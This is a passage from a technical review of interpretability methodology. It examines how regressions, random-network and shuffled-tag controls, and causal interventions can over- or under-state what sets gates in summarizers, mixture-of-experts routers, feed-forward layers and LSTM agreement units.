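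Class averages alone are not enough to calculate how much variance the classes explain. Suppose a gate averages 0.70 on nouns and 0.69 on prepositions, and the two are equally common. Word class explains 86% of the variance if the standard deviation within each class is 0.002, but only 20% if it is 0.01. Neither study reports the spread within word classes.

### A gate that seemed to detect function words

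In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) found a correlation between a gate and function words but argued against the obvious explanation for it.

The gate controls a shortcut. A feed-forward layer multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Without the nonlinear function, the two multiplications would reduce to one, which is much cheaper. To find out how often the function matters, Balogh fitted a linear replacement for each layer, using 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The cost of the replacement at each token is

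$$\delta=L_{lin}-L_{full}$$

where $L_{full}$ is the original model's loss on the next token, and $L_{lin}$ is the loss with the replacement. (The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token.) The simplest gate is a logistic regression on the layer's input vector, with 1,025 parameters in GPT-2 Medium. It learns to predict whether $\delta$ is at or below its median, and sends tokens to the linear replacement when its output is above 0.5.

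In the GPT-2 models, such gates sent 25% to 56% of tokens to the replacement while raising perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by less than 1%. The gates were not very accurate, with an AUC between 0.54 and 0.61 in GPT-2 Medium. AUC is the chance that a gate scores a random token from the half with lower $\delta$ above a random token from the half with higher $\delta$, so guessing gives 0.5. The low accuracy did little harm because most mistakes had little effect on prediction error. At layer 12, the median of $\delta$ was 0.003, although the top 5% of tokens had values above 0.45.

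The gate's direction in input space correlated with whether a token was a function word, with absolute correlations from 0.18 to 0.62 across the layers of GPT-2 Medium (R-squared from 0.03 to 0.38). This suggested that either function words or content words need the nonlinear function, but not both.

Balogh then tried to predict $\delta$ itself from 13 features, including word frequency, part of speech and position, on 50,000 tokens. R-squared was 0.002 at layer 1, 0.013 at layer 12 and 0.008 at layer 23. The correlation between $\delta$ and function-word status was 0.002 at layer 1 and 0.05 at layer 23.

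Next, Balogh split the gate's input into the token's embedding (its initial vector) and everything that earlier layers had added, and trained a separate gate on each part. The AUC scores were as follows:

| Layer | Full input | Embedding only | Context only | "Token type" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.536 | 0.533 | 0.538 | 0.545 |
| 12 | 0.579 | 0.568 | 0.575 | 0.579 |
| 23 | 0.609 | 0.567 | 0.605 | 0.607 |

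Balogh concludes that context is sufficient and that token identity adds essentially nothing. The table supports the first claim better than the second. At layers 1 and 12, the embedding alone does almost as well as the full input. The context part can also contain information about the token, because earlier layers may have added it. Balogh doesn't explain the last column, but elsewhere uses "token type" for categories such as content words and punctuation. If the column has the same meaning, a few categories predict the outcome about as well as the full input.

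The last test used new text. Balogh listed 221 tokens that seemed to need the nonlinear function at layer 12, because their average $\delta$ was above 0.05 over at least ten occurrences. The next step was to measure $\delta$ for the same tokens in other Wikipedia articles and in passages of fiction:

| | Other Wikipedia articles | Fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Listed tokens found | 149 | 100 |
| Average still above 0.05 | 47 (31.5%) | 22 (22.0%) |
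| Correlation with original averages | 0.041 | −0.062 |

In the other Wikipedia articles, 40 of the 149 tokens had a negative average, so the linear replacement did better on them than the original layer. Balogh calls the link with function words an "epiphenomenon", a by-product of the contexts in which function words occur. On this view, the gate responds to properties of the context, such as its predictability, that happen to differ between function words and content words.

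### Noise in the averages for single words

The correlations between corpora are close to zero. But they would be low even if words differed consistently in how much they need the nonlinear function, because $\delta$ is so skewed that a few large values can determine an average over ten occurrences.

For example, suppose that $\delta$ is always either 0 or 1. In every corpus, it is 1 at 10% of occurrences for half of all words and at 2% for the other half, so the first group needs the nonlinear function five times as often. If each word occurs ten times in each of two corpora, the words' average $\delta$ values in the two corpora still have a correlation of only about 0.23, because chance affects both sets of averages.

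Selection lowers the correlation further, because Balogh's list contains only tokens with high averages in the first corpus, which removes much of the variation between words. In the example, a word has an average above 0.05 if $\delta$ is 1 at least once in its ten occurrences. Among words that meet this condition in the first corpus, the correlation between the two corpora falls to about 0.09. With 149 words, a measured correlation of 0.041 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.12 to 0.20, which includes the example's value.

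The share of listed tokens that stayed above 0.05 is also hard to interpret, because Balogh doesn't report what share of all tokens in the new texts exceeds 0.05. If that share were 10%, the listed tokens would be about three times as likely as others to exceed 0.05, but if it were 30%, the list would be nearly useless for predicting which tokens do.

A simple check would be to split one corpus into two random halves and correlate the word averages between them. If the halves also disagree, noise explains at least part of the disagreement between corpora. If they agree well, the needs of individual words change with the text.

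The new-text test also measures $\delta$, whereas the original correlation was with the gate. Balogh writes that the correlation "evaporated on new text", but the paper doesn't report the gate's correlation with function words on new text. That correlation may well have persisted, because the gate is a fixed function of its input vector, and if function words have distinctive vectors in one text, they probably have them in another.

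Balogh's results therefore support the narrower conclusion that function-word status is a very poor predictor of how much a given token needs the nonlinear function, since its correlations with $\delta$ on 50,000 tokens are tiny. It is still unknown whether the gate separates function words from content words on new text.

The answer also seems to depend on how one measures the need for nonlinearity. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026), Balogh studied the smaller GPT-2 Small and measured how far a layer's output was from its best linear approximation, regardless of the effect on the loss. By this measure, function words were again associated with nonlinearity. One pattern of neuron activity, typical of words such as "a", "and" and "the", was 41 times as common among slightly nonlinear tokens as among nearly linear ones. Balogh describes the layer as "a soft part-of-speech tagger". The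 two studies differ in model and measure, so either could explain the contrast.

### Random networks

*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* also includes a control with random weights. In the last layer of the trained model, one neuron is active on 94.7% of tokens when seven others are all inactive, but on only 0.5% when all seven are active. In an untrained copy of the model, that neuron is active on about 78% of tokens whether or not the others are active. The pattern must therefore come from training, but it may not be general, since Balogh didn't find the same clean pattern in two larger GPT-2 models.

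*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends controls of this kind for the whole field. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. It tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared significant by chance.

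Studies of gates can involve a similar number of tests. Checking each of OLMoE-1B-7B's 1,024 experts against a dozen word classes takes 12,288 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 600 would be significant even if routing were unrelated to word class.

A correction for multiple tests solves that problem, but the paper is more concerned with results that survive the correction and also appear in random networks. The proposed remedy is to repeat the entire analysis on many copies of the network with random weights. If $T$ is the result for the trained network, such as an R-squared, and $T_1,\dots,T_B$ are the results for $B$ random networks, the p-value is

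$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}$$

where the numerator counts the random networks that do at least as well as the trained one. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

*The Dead Salmons* applies this test to BERT, an early Transformer. Linear probes predicted part-of-speech tags from every layer much better than chance. But only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on random networks, because the embeddings already contain information about tags, which remains after passing through random layers. The other layers also contain this information, but the probes' accuracy doesn't show that training put it there.

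R-squared can be misleading in the same way. A linear model predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the embeddings of their names in Pythia-160M, a small language model, with an R-squared of about 0.45. After the embeddings had passed through layers with random weights, R-squared was still about 0.38. An R-squared of 0.4 from a trained layer would therefore be weak evidence that the layer computes anything about geography.

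The paper distinguishes such errors from a problem that tests on random networks cannot solve. Several incompatible explanations may fit the same data equally well, as when different causal structures produce the same R-squared.

An untrained summarizer would write nonsense, and its summaries would have no meaningful tags. To test the copy switch, a researcher could instead feed the trained model's summaries to the random networks word by word and record their gate values. These values would probably lie close together, because networks usually start with small weights. The researcher should therefore report the gate's standard deviation along with R-squared.

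Another control randomizes only the gate and keeps the rest of the trained network. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) includes a version of this control. In one condition, the router kept its random starting weights while the rest of the model trained. Routing still depended on category, but less than with a trained router. In another condition, the model picked experts at random for every token, and the dependence fell almost to zero, as expected, because random choices cannot depend on the token.

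The same control would help interpret Balogh's correlations of 0.18 to 0.62. If function words have distinctive input vectors, many random directions will separate them from other words to some extent. A correlation of 0.3 would mean little if random directions often reached 0.3. Balogh does not report this comparison.

### Arbitrary values for six words

To see how tags can explain a gate that has nothing to do with grammar, suppose that an untrained network gives each word an arbitrary gate value, the same wherever the word occurs. A small language has six equally frequent words:

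| Word | Tag | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| . | . | 0.9 |
| the | DT | 0.3 |
| a | DT | 0.5 |
| dog | NN | 0.2 |
| cat | NN | 0.6 |
| rain | NN | 0.7 |

The average gate value is 0.9 for the full stop, 0.4 for determiners and 0.5 for nouns. The squared deviations from the overall mean add up to 0.333, and those from the tag averages add up to 0.16. R-squared is 1 − 0.16/0.333 = 0.52, so the three tags explain 52% of the variance.

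Most of this is to be expected. If $n$ equally frequent words have arbitrary values and $k$ tags, the tags explain on average

$$\frac{k-1}{n-1}$$

of the variance. The $n$ values can differ from their mean in $n-1$ independent ways, and the $k$ tag averages can match $k-1$ of them. For three tags and six words, this gives 2/5, or 40%. The full stop makes the effect easy to see, because it is the only word with its tag and so always matches its tag's average exactly.

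A real vocabulary is much larger. With 45 tags and 50,000 equally frequent words, the expected R-squared would be 44/49,999, or less than 0.1%. But a few words account for a large share of any real text, and some of them have a tag almost to themselves. If $p_w$ is word $w$'s share of all tokens and $P_w$ is the share of all tokens that have the same tag as $w$, the expected R-squared is roughly

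$$\frac{\sum_w p_w^2/P_w-\sum_w p_w^2}{1-\sum_w p_w^2}$$

Suppose that full stops and commas each make up 5% of a text and "to" makes up 2%, and that each of the three has its own tag, as in the usual English tag set. "The" makes up 5% of the text and half of all determiners, and every other word is rare. The first sum is then 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.025 = 0.145, and the expected R-squared is about 0.14. This is an average over many arbitrary gates, and a gate that happens to give full stops an extreme value will have a much higher R-squared.

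Adjusted R-squared doesn't correct for this, because its sample size is the number of tokens. If each of the six words occurs 1,000 times, the text has 6,000 tokens, and the adjusted figure is still 0.52. But the text contains only six independent gate values, one per word, and the same correction with $n=6$ lowers the figure to 0.20. A held-out test on new sentences doesn't help either, since the same words would recur with the same values.

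### Arbitrary labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed a similar problem with probes. A probe that predicts tags from hidden states may identify each word and memorize its tag. To measure this, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 tags and used that tag in every sentence. For example, "dog" might always be tagged as a past-tense verb and "ran" as a determiner. A probe can learn these tags only word by word because they follow no grammatical pattern. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task and define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

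A linear probe on ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% on real tags and 92.8% on random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The network's high accuracy on real tags is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo, because it could have done nearly as well by memorizing a tag for each word.

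The control task also caught a difference that a random-network comparison would have missed. Hewitt and Liang ran linear probes on ELMo's second layer and on an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's word vectors:

| | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

On real tags, the trained layer is only 0.3 points better than the untrained one, but random tags are much harder to learn from it. The probe therefore probably relies less on recognizing individual words in the trained layer, and the 0.3-point gain may understate what training added.

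Later work has criticized control tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. This accuracy therefore depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe's capacity to memorize. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags remove the ambiguity of real language, because a word like "love", which can be a noun or a verb, always has the same label in a control task.

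A regression that predicts a gate needs a different control, because the tags are now the predictors and may fit values that belong to individual words. A researcher can keep the gate values fixed, shuffle the tags across the words in the vocabulary, and refit the model. For example, "dog" might take the tag of "the" at every occurrence. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how much variance arbitrary groups of words explain, and the p-value formula for random networks applies too.

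In the six-word language, there are 60 ways to assign one full-stop tag, two determiner tags and three noun tags. R-squared is at least 0.52 in 20 of them, including the real one, so a third of all possible assignments fit at least as well as the real tags.

The shuffle must apply to words, not tokens. Shuffling the tags of individual tokens would give different tags to different occurrences of "the". The shuffled tags would then explain almost nothing, and the real tags would seem to explain a lot by comparison, even for an arbitrary gate.

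It's also better to shuffle tags only among words of similar frequency. Shuffling them across the whole vocabulary of the CNN/DailyMail summaries would usually give the full stop the tag of a rare word, often a noun, and put it in a large group where its high gate values hardly affect the average. R-squared would then fall sharply, mainly because the full stop no longer had its own tag. If the shuffle were limited to words of similar frequency, the full stop might take the comma's tag, which would still separate it from the other words.

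Some words have more than one tag. To make the comparison fair, a researcher can give each word its most common tag in both the real and the shuffled fits. The researcher can then test separately whether the gate changes when the same word is used as a different part of speech.

Wilber and colleagues do not report a shuffle of this kind, so nobody knows how much of their 59% an arbitrary grouping of words would account for. If shuffled tags explained 50%, the real tags would have only a small advantage. A result of 15% would mean that words in the same class have similar gate values, not just that each word's own gate values are consistent.

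### What each control rules out

Each control eliminates one explanation for a high R-squared, and each has a kind of gate that can pass it without responding to grammar:

| Control | A clear pass rules out | A gate that could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| New text | A coincidence in the original text | One with an arbitrary fixed value for each word |
| Random networks | An effect of the network's design and the text alone | A trained gate that responds to word frequency |
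| Tags shuffled across words | Arbitrary values for individual words | One that responds to another property that words of a class share |

If the relationship between the features and the gate disappears on new text, it was either a coincidence or specific to the first kind of text. If random networks give an equally high R-squared, the trained gate may still respond to grammar, but its R-squared is no evidence that it does. If shuffled tags predict the gate equally well, the gate probably varies by word, and the grammatical classes add nothing to the explanation.

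A gate that responds only to how predictable the next word is could pass all three tests. Predictability differs between word classes in most texts, a network has to learn it from data, and it tends to be similar for words of the same class. To distinguish such a gate from one that responds to word class, a researcher would have to vary predictability while holding word class fixed, or the reverse.

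## Changing the gate and the units behind it

Researchers can test what sets a gate's value by changing the text or the network and recording the gate, and they can test what the value does by changing the gate and recording the output. A regression on linguistic features bears only on what sets the value, and a gate can vary with grammar even at tokens where its value doesn't affect the output.

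### A gate's value and its effect

Suppose both of the summarizer's distributions give the full stop a probability of 0.9. The mixture is then $0.9\,p_{gen}+0.9\,(1-p_{gen})=0.9$, so changing $p_{gen}$ does not affect the full stop's probability. In general, a word's probability changes by the change in $p_{gen}$ times the derivative given earlier, $P_{vocab}(w)-P_{copy}(w)$.

To estimate where a word came from, imagine that the program first picks one of the two distributions, choosing the vocabulary with probability $p_{gen}$, and then draws a word from it. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an emitted word $w$ came from the generator is

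$$\frac{p_{gen}\,P_{vocab}(w)}{p_{gen}\,P_{vocab}(w)+(1-p_{gen})\,P_{copy}(w)}$$

The table gives this probability for some invented cases, along with the effect of lowering $p_{gen}$.

| Word | $p_{gen}$ | $P_{vocab}$ | $P_{copy}$ | Probability it came from the generator | Change in the word's probability if $p_{gen}$ falls by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop that also comes next in the article | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 |
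| Full stop that cuts a copied sentence short | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.99 | −0.085 |
| Verb that the article does not suggest | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.75 | −0.055 |
| Name outside the vocabulary | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | +0.08 |

The two full stops have the same $p_{gen}$, but lowering it affects only one of them. The verb probably came from the generator even though $p_{gen}$ favors copying. (The real program searches for likely words in the mixture and never picks one distribution, so the formula divides the credit for a word and does not recover an actual event.)

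In the CNN/DailyMail summaries, $p_{gen}$ averages 0.915 at real full stops, although 52% of them end a five-token sequence that also occurs in the article. Even if $p_{gen}$ were 1 at the other full stops, it would have to average at least (0.915 − 0.48)/0.52, or about 0.84, at that 52%. A high value may have little effect there. Wilber and colleagues could have computed $P_{vocab}-P_{copy}$ for each emitted word from the distributions they recorded. Regressing that difference on the tags would show which classes of word $p_{gen}$ matters for.

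### Forcing the summarizer to generate

Wilber and colleagues did change the switch directly. They replaced $p_{gen}$ at every step with

$$p^*_{gen}=p_{min}+(1-p_{min})\,p_{gen}$$

and generated summaries with $p_{min}$ at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A setting of 0 leaves the model as it was, and a setting of 1 rules out copying. At 0.5, a name with a $p_{gen}$ of 0.05 moves up to 0.525, while a full stop at 0.915 moves only to 0.96.

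For any setting below 1, the new values are a linear function of the old ones over a fixed set of tokens, so a linear model explains the same share of the variance in both. At a setting of 0.75, part-of-speech tags would still explain 59% of the variance over the original summaries, although the summarizer would write different ones. R-squared therefore does not show even a large change in how much the model relies on its vocabulary.

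At settings of 0.25 and 0.5, the summary of the article about Raheem Sterling still consisted of copied sentences, cut short in the same places, except that its last sentence now repeated the one before. A setting of 0.5 would raise the average value of the switch over the tokens of the original summaries from 0.20 to 0.60. At 0.75 the synonyms appeared, along with a false count of Sterling's goals. At 1 the summary opened with a match between two Manchester clubs that the article doesn't mention, gave Sterling's age as 19 instead of 20, and ended with an invitation to click for more news.

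The summaries of two other articles contained even less paraphrase. At a setting of 0.75, the summary of an article about the fashion model Bella Hadid gave the same short statement about her age four times. The summary of an article about a speed camera shortened and repeated sentences from the article. At a setting of 1, the Hadid summary had placeholders for unknown words in place of names, and the speed camera summary began with a warning about graphic content.

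Wilber and colleagues read the resulting 15 summaries of three articles by hand. They chose the articles at random, which guards against picking striking cases, but they did not count synonyms or errors over a larger set. The sample shows that the switch affects the text and that forcing it upward can produce false statements, but it is too small to show how often either happens.

The experiment may also underestimate what the generator could learn to do. During training, the gradient that improves the vocabulary distribution at a given step is proportional to $p_{gen}$:

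$$\frac{\partial \log P(w^*)}{\partial P_{vocab}(w^*)}=\frac{p_{gen}}{P(w^*)}$$

For a given final probability of the correct word, the vocabulary distribution is therefore trained least at steps where the switch value is low, which are also the steps where a high $p_{min}$ changes the mixture most. Still, the XSum model, which learned to generate nearly every word, also made up facts, which supports Wilber and colleagues' view that the design paraphrases poorly.

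None of this tests the regression's findings, because raising the switch everywhere cannot show whether boundaries or word classes set it. It also cannot test the claim that the model uses generation to cut sentences short. If that claim is right, lowering the switch should make sentences longer. After "ready to sign a new contract", for example, a low enough $p_{gen}$ should let the copy distribution continue with "at". The formula for $p^*_{gen}$ can only raise the switch, and Wilber and colleagues do not report lowering it.

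### From a syntax unit to a gate

The study of number agreement by Lakretz and colleagues comes much closer to explaining what sets a gate. Their LSTM language model had two layers of 650 units. They gave it the start of a sentence and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the correct form of the verb than to the wrong one. Then they repeated the test for each of the 1,300 units in turn, with that unit's activation fixed at zero.

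Only two units severely reduced accuracy when switched off. For sentences like "the boy near the cars greets the guy", switching off unit 988 cut accuracy from 87.2% to 54.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Switching off unit 776 cut it from 92.0% to 48.0% for plural subjects followed by a singular noun. The gates of these two units preserve the subject's number until the verb.

Lakretz and colleagues suspected that units tracking sentence structure control those gates. They looked for these units with the regression mentioned earlier, which predicts syntactic depth from the activity of all the units with a held-out R-squared of 0.85. To keep units that merely count words from appearing to track depth, they generated sentences with known structures and sampled words evenly from every combination of positions 7 to 12 and depths 3 to 8. This gave 4,033 words from 1,303 sentences.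 Including word frequency in the regression made almost no difference.

Lakretz and colleagues then selected the few units whose regression weights lay more than three standard deviations from the mean. They note that weights can mislead when units are correlated, so they switched off the whole group and compared the damage with that from switching off 1,000 random groups of the same size. Switching off the selected units did significantly more harm in four of the five reported tests with an intervening noun, and in the fifth the p-value was 0.052.

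One unit in the group, number 1150, had a clear pattern. Its activity rose between the subject and its verb and dropped right after the verb, even when two other nouns and two other verbs came in between. The last step was to look at its connections. The forget gate of unit 776 is a sigmoid of a sum, and one term in that sum is

$$U_{776,1150}\,h_{1150}$$

where $h_{1150}$ is the activity of unit 1150 and $U_{776,1150}$ is the weight of the connection. A large positive term pushes the gate toward 1. After scaling each incoming weight by the activity of the unit it comes from, Lakretz and colleagues found that unit 1150 had exceptional connections to both number units:

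| Connection from unit 1150 to | Forget gate | Input gate |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 776 (plural) | +8.1 | −16.2 |
| Unit 988 (singular) | +11.2 | −7.2 |

The values are in standard deviations from the mean of the incoming weights. While unit 1150 is active, it helps keep the forget gates open and the input gates shut, so the stored grammatical number is preserved and later nouns cannot overwrite it.

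This evidence goes further than a regression fit because it identifies a term in the gate's formula. Regressing the forget gate on a label for "between subject and verb" would probably also give a high R-squared, but it could not show how the information reaches the gate. Here the connection exists and has the right sign for both kinds of gate, and switching off the group of units that includes unit 1150 harms the behavior that the gates support.

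Part of the argument still rests on correlation. The description of unit 1150 is based on its activity in several sentence types, and a unit that tracked how strongly the model predicts a verb would behave much the same way. The group experiment measured agreement but not the gates. Lakretz and colleagues had also switched off each unit separately, and only 776 and 988 consistently reduced accuracy to chance in the harder tests, so other inputs can apparently keep the gates working without unit 1150. The missing experiment is to force unit 1150's activity down mid-sentence and record the forget gates of 776 and 988.

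In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) first repeated the earlier work on 20 Italian models with different random starting points. In 19 of them, the most important unit had the same gate pattern, and on average switching off two units reduced agreement accuracy for plural subjects to chance. They then reasoned that so few units could not store two grammatical numbers at once. In a sentence like "The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids", the units would still hold the number of "son" when the model reads "girl". They therefore expected the model to get "avoids" right and "loves" wrong.

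The control sentences, such as "The son says that the friend next to the boy knows", begin with the same words as the nested sentences, apart from "says". That word completes the first subject's dependency and frees the units before the second subject arrives, so the model should succeed. As predicted, the model's accuracy fell below chance on the inner verb of the nested sentences. People also found that verb harder, but they stayed above chance. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), a review, explains that the model has to use other units for the inner verb, and these follow the most recent noun regardless of structure. Random guessing would be right half the time, so accuracy below chance fits this explanation well.

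### Rerouting tokens

Recent experiments on routers mostly test the effects of the choice of experts. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* compares each choice with alternatives that use the same amount of computation. The researchers took Qwen3-30B-A3B's correct solutions to difficult math problems. At each token, they replaced the eight experts chosen in the last layer with each of 32 other sets of eight, drawn from the 32 highest-scoring experts with some added randomness, and recorded the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

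| Average probability with the alternatives | Share of tokens | Probability with the chosen experts | Probability with the best set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 78.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 14.3% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| 0.5 or less | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

On nearly four fifths of tokens, the choice among high-scoring experts hardly affects the next token. A regression of routing on part of speech gives each of these tokens as much weight as one where the choice matters, so a high R-squared could mostly describe choices that hardly matter. But the experiment changes one layer at a time and doesn't follow the effect on later tokens.

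The gap of 20.4 points on the hardest tokens overstates the router's mistakes. The best of 33 sets can be identified only after seeing the next token, and with that many sets, some set will usually do better by luck. The researchers retrained only the last layer's router to choose the better sets more often. This slightly improved results on new competition problems, so some of the gap reflects avoidable mistakes. But on the original solutions, the gap for the hardest tokens was 19.2 points before retraining and 21.9 after, so most of it probably comes from picking the best set in hindsight.

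Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, steered the same model toward particular experts. They ran example words through the model, noted which expert most often ranked first in each layer, and added a constant to that expert's score during generation. Their clearest result was for the colon in Python code such as "total:", after which the model normally writes a data type. Steering this colon toward the experts that handle colons in clock times raised the share of digits in the output from 9% to 79%, while steering it toward random experts with the same constant gave a share of 2%.

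The colons in type annotations, clock times and lists have different top experts in 26 of the 32 steered layers. A word lookup would treat all three alike, as would a tag set with a single tag for colons. So neither can explain this routing difference, even though it can change the output.

Steering toward a topic had much less effect on the text. Athmaram and colleagues built a path from Chinese words about religion and tested it on 60 neutral English prompts. Religious words became about seven times as likely as with random experts, but their total probability was still only 0.8%, and the text barely changed. One reason for the difference may be that each generated digit makes another more likely. Steering only the first generated token raised the share of digits to 21%, and steering the first four raised it to 60%. A gate's effect on a text therefore depends partly on how the model responds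 to the words it has already generated.

These experiments show that certain experts can produce an effect when a researcher forces the model to use them, but not that the model relies on them in ordinary use. Athmaram and colleagues removed one expert that the router had chosen on its own, and this did not reliably make religious words less likely than removing a comparable expert did.

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* reports stronger effects from removal, in a model with only about 80 million parameters and an unusually simple kind of expert. Blocking one expert labeled "temporal" lowered the probability of words about time by 33.7%, and blocking one labeled "geographic" lowered the probability of words about places by 23.2%. Blocking random experts had no effect, but this is a weak comparison because each layer has 1,024 experts and uses about a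 dozen per token, so a random expert would rarely have been active anyway. Blocking the experts labeled for numbers and for connecting words such as "moreover" also did almost nothing, because the router rarely selected them for the test prompts. A fairer control would block another expert that the router had selected, as Athmaram and colleagues did.

### Unnatural states, backups and mixed units

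An intervention can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use. The top expert for a token in Qwen3-30B-A3B normally has a weight of about 0.42, but steering raised it to about 0.96. When Athmaram and colleagues set the weight near 0.42 instead, the religion experts still made religious words 3.45 times as likely as in the unmodified model. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared.

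*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common methods push hidden states outside their natural range. This is often harmless, but it can also activate parts of the network that ordinary text never uses, so that the experiment produces the expected result for the wrong reason.

To measure this risk, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) planted extra pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so normal behavior was unchanged. The study then used a standard method that learns which direction in the hidden state to swap between two prompts to make the model write "he" instead of "she" or the reverse. For three of the four types of pathway, between 81% and 100% of the successful swaps depended mainly on the planted pathways, which the model did not use to produce its own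 answers.

The results were more reassuring in unmodified models, where at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods depended on neurons outside their usual range. But the check for such neurons can miss problems. When Liu and Chen planted pathways that kept each neuron within its usual range and made only the combination unusual, the check caught at most 2.6% of the successes that relied on them. Forcing the copy switch upward creates a similar situation, because a $p_{gen}$ of 0.76 is ordinary on its own but unusual at a step where everything else in the decoder favors copying a name.

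Backup pathways cause the opposite error, because a part of the network can matter even when removing it changes nothing. Switching off units 776 and 988 did not harm agreement in the simplest sentences, where the verb directly follows the subject. Lakretz and colleagues found ten other units that carry the number of the most recent noun, and switching those off harmed agreement in the simplest sentences significantly more than switching off random sets of ten units.

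Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, measured how much of a behavior depends on a chosen set of parts. They studied Pythia-1B, a Transformer, with pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". Let $G$ be the average log of the ratio between the probability of the right verb form and that of the wrong one. If $G$ falls to $G_{avg}$ when the chosen parts are held at their average activity, then

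$$\text{necessity}=\frac{G-G_{avg}}{G}$$

Sufficiency measures how far the model's preference moves toward the other sentence's verb when the parts' activity is replaced with their activity from that sentence. A value of 100% means that this replacement changes the preference as much as swapping the subject does.

Just 18 neurons and one attention head had a necessity of 78% ($G$ fell from 3.48 to 0.76) and a sufficiency of 83%. The rest of the effect must come through other parts of the network. Yao and colleagues identify a second head and some neurons at the preposition that also carry number, and we would expect incomplete necessity in a network with such backups.

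*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) describes switching off the 1% of units that responded most to grammar in seven language models. Accuracy on a large set of grammar tests fell by an average of 20.91% in one model but only 0.76% in another. The second model may have other units that can take over, or the method may have missed its most important units, and it can be hard to tell which.

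Removing a unit also differs from removing a feature. Yao and colleagues found a single direction in the attention head's 256-dimensional output in Pythia-1B that carries the subject's grammatical number. Removing only this direction had a necessity of 71%, compared with 67% for the whole head, and removing the other 255 directions slightly strengthened agreement. So the head also contains a little information that works against the right verb form, and switching off the whole head removes that information along with the subject's number. If a unit has several unrelated functions, the damage from ablating it may have nothing to do with the feature that led a researcher to choose that unit.

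### The missing experiment for the copy switch

The association between the copy switch and syntactic boundaries could be tested with minimal pairs, which differ in the size of the boundary but have the same word after it. One pair might be:

- Since the weekend the club has signed two players.
- The manager of the club has signed two players.

In both sentences "has" is the sixth word, follows "the club", has the same tag and lies two edges below the root. Its edge distance is 4 in the first sentence and 6 in the second, because in the second "the club" is at the end of a longer noun phrase.

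The researcher would put both sentences in the same article, so that copying leads to "has" in either case, and swap their order in half of the articles. The summarizer would receive each sentence word by word, so the switch could not affect the text. The researcher would then measure $p_{gen}$ at the step that would produce "has".

We can use the regression's coefficient of 0.018 for edge distance to write down a prediction beforehand. If the coefficient is per standard deviation, and a standard deviation is about two edges, $p_{gen}$ should be about 0.018 higher in the second sentence. If the switch responds only to how predictable the next word is, $p_{gen}$ should be the same in both sentences, provided that "has" is equally predictable in both. The summarizer's two entropies at that step would help to check whether it is.

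Detecting an effect as small as 0.018 would not require a large experiment. If the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of 0.1, about 240 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% threshold. The pairs should use many nouns, verbs and sentence patterns, since "the manager" and "the weekend" differ in more than the boundary that follows them.

Full stops allow a test with a potentially larger effect. The researcher would feed the summarizer the sentence about Sterling's contract up to "contract", once with the original article and once with a version whose sentence also ends there. The previous word and the full stop to come are the same in both cases. If the switch rises because the summarizer is cutting a sentence short, it should be lower with the edited article, where there is nothing to cut. If it rises before full stops in general, it should stay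 about the same. The switch averages at least 0.84 at full stops that the model could have copied, which suggests that any drop would be modest.

Wilber and colleagues report no experiment of this kind, although neither test requires any new training.
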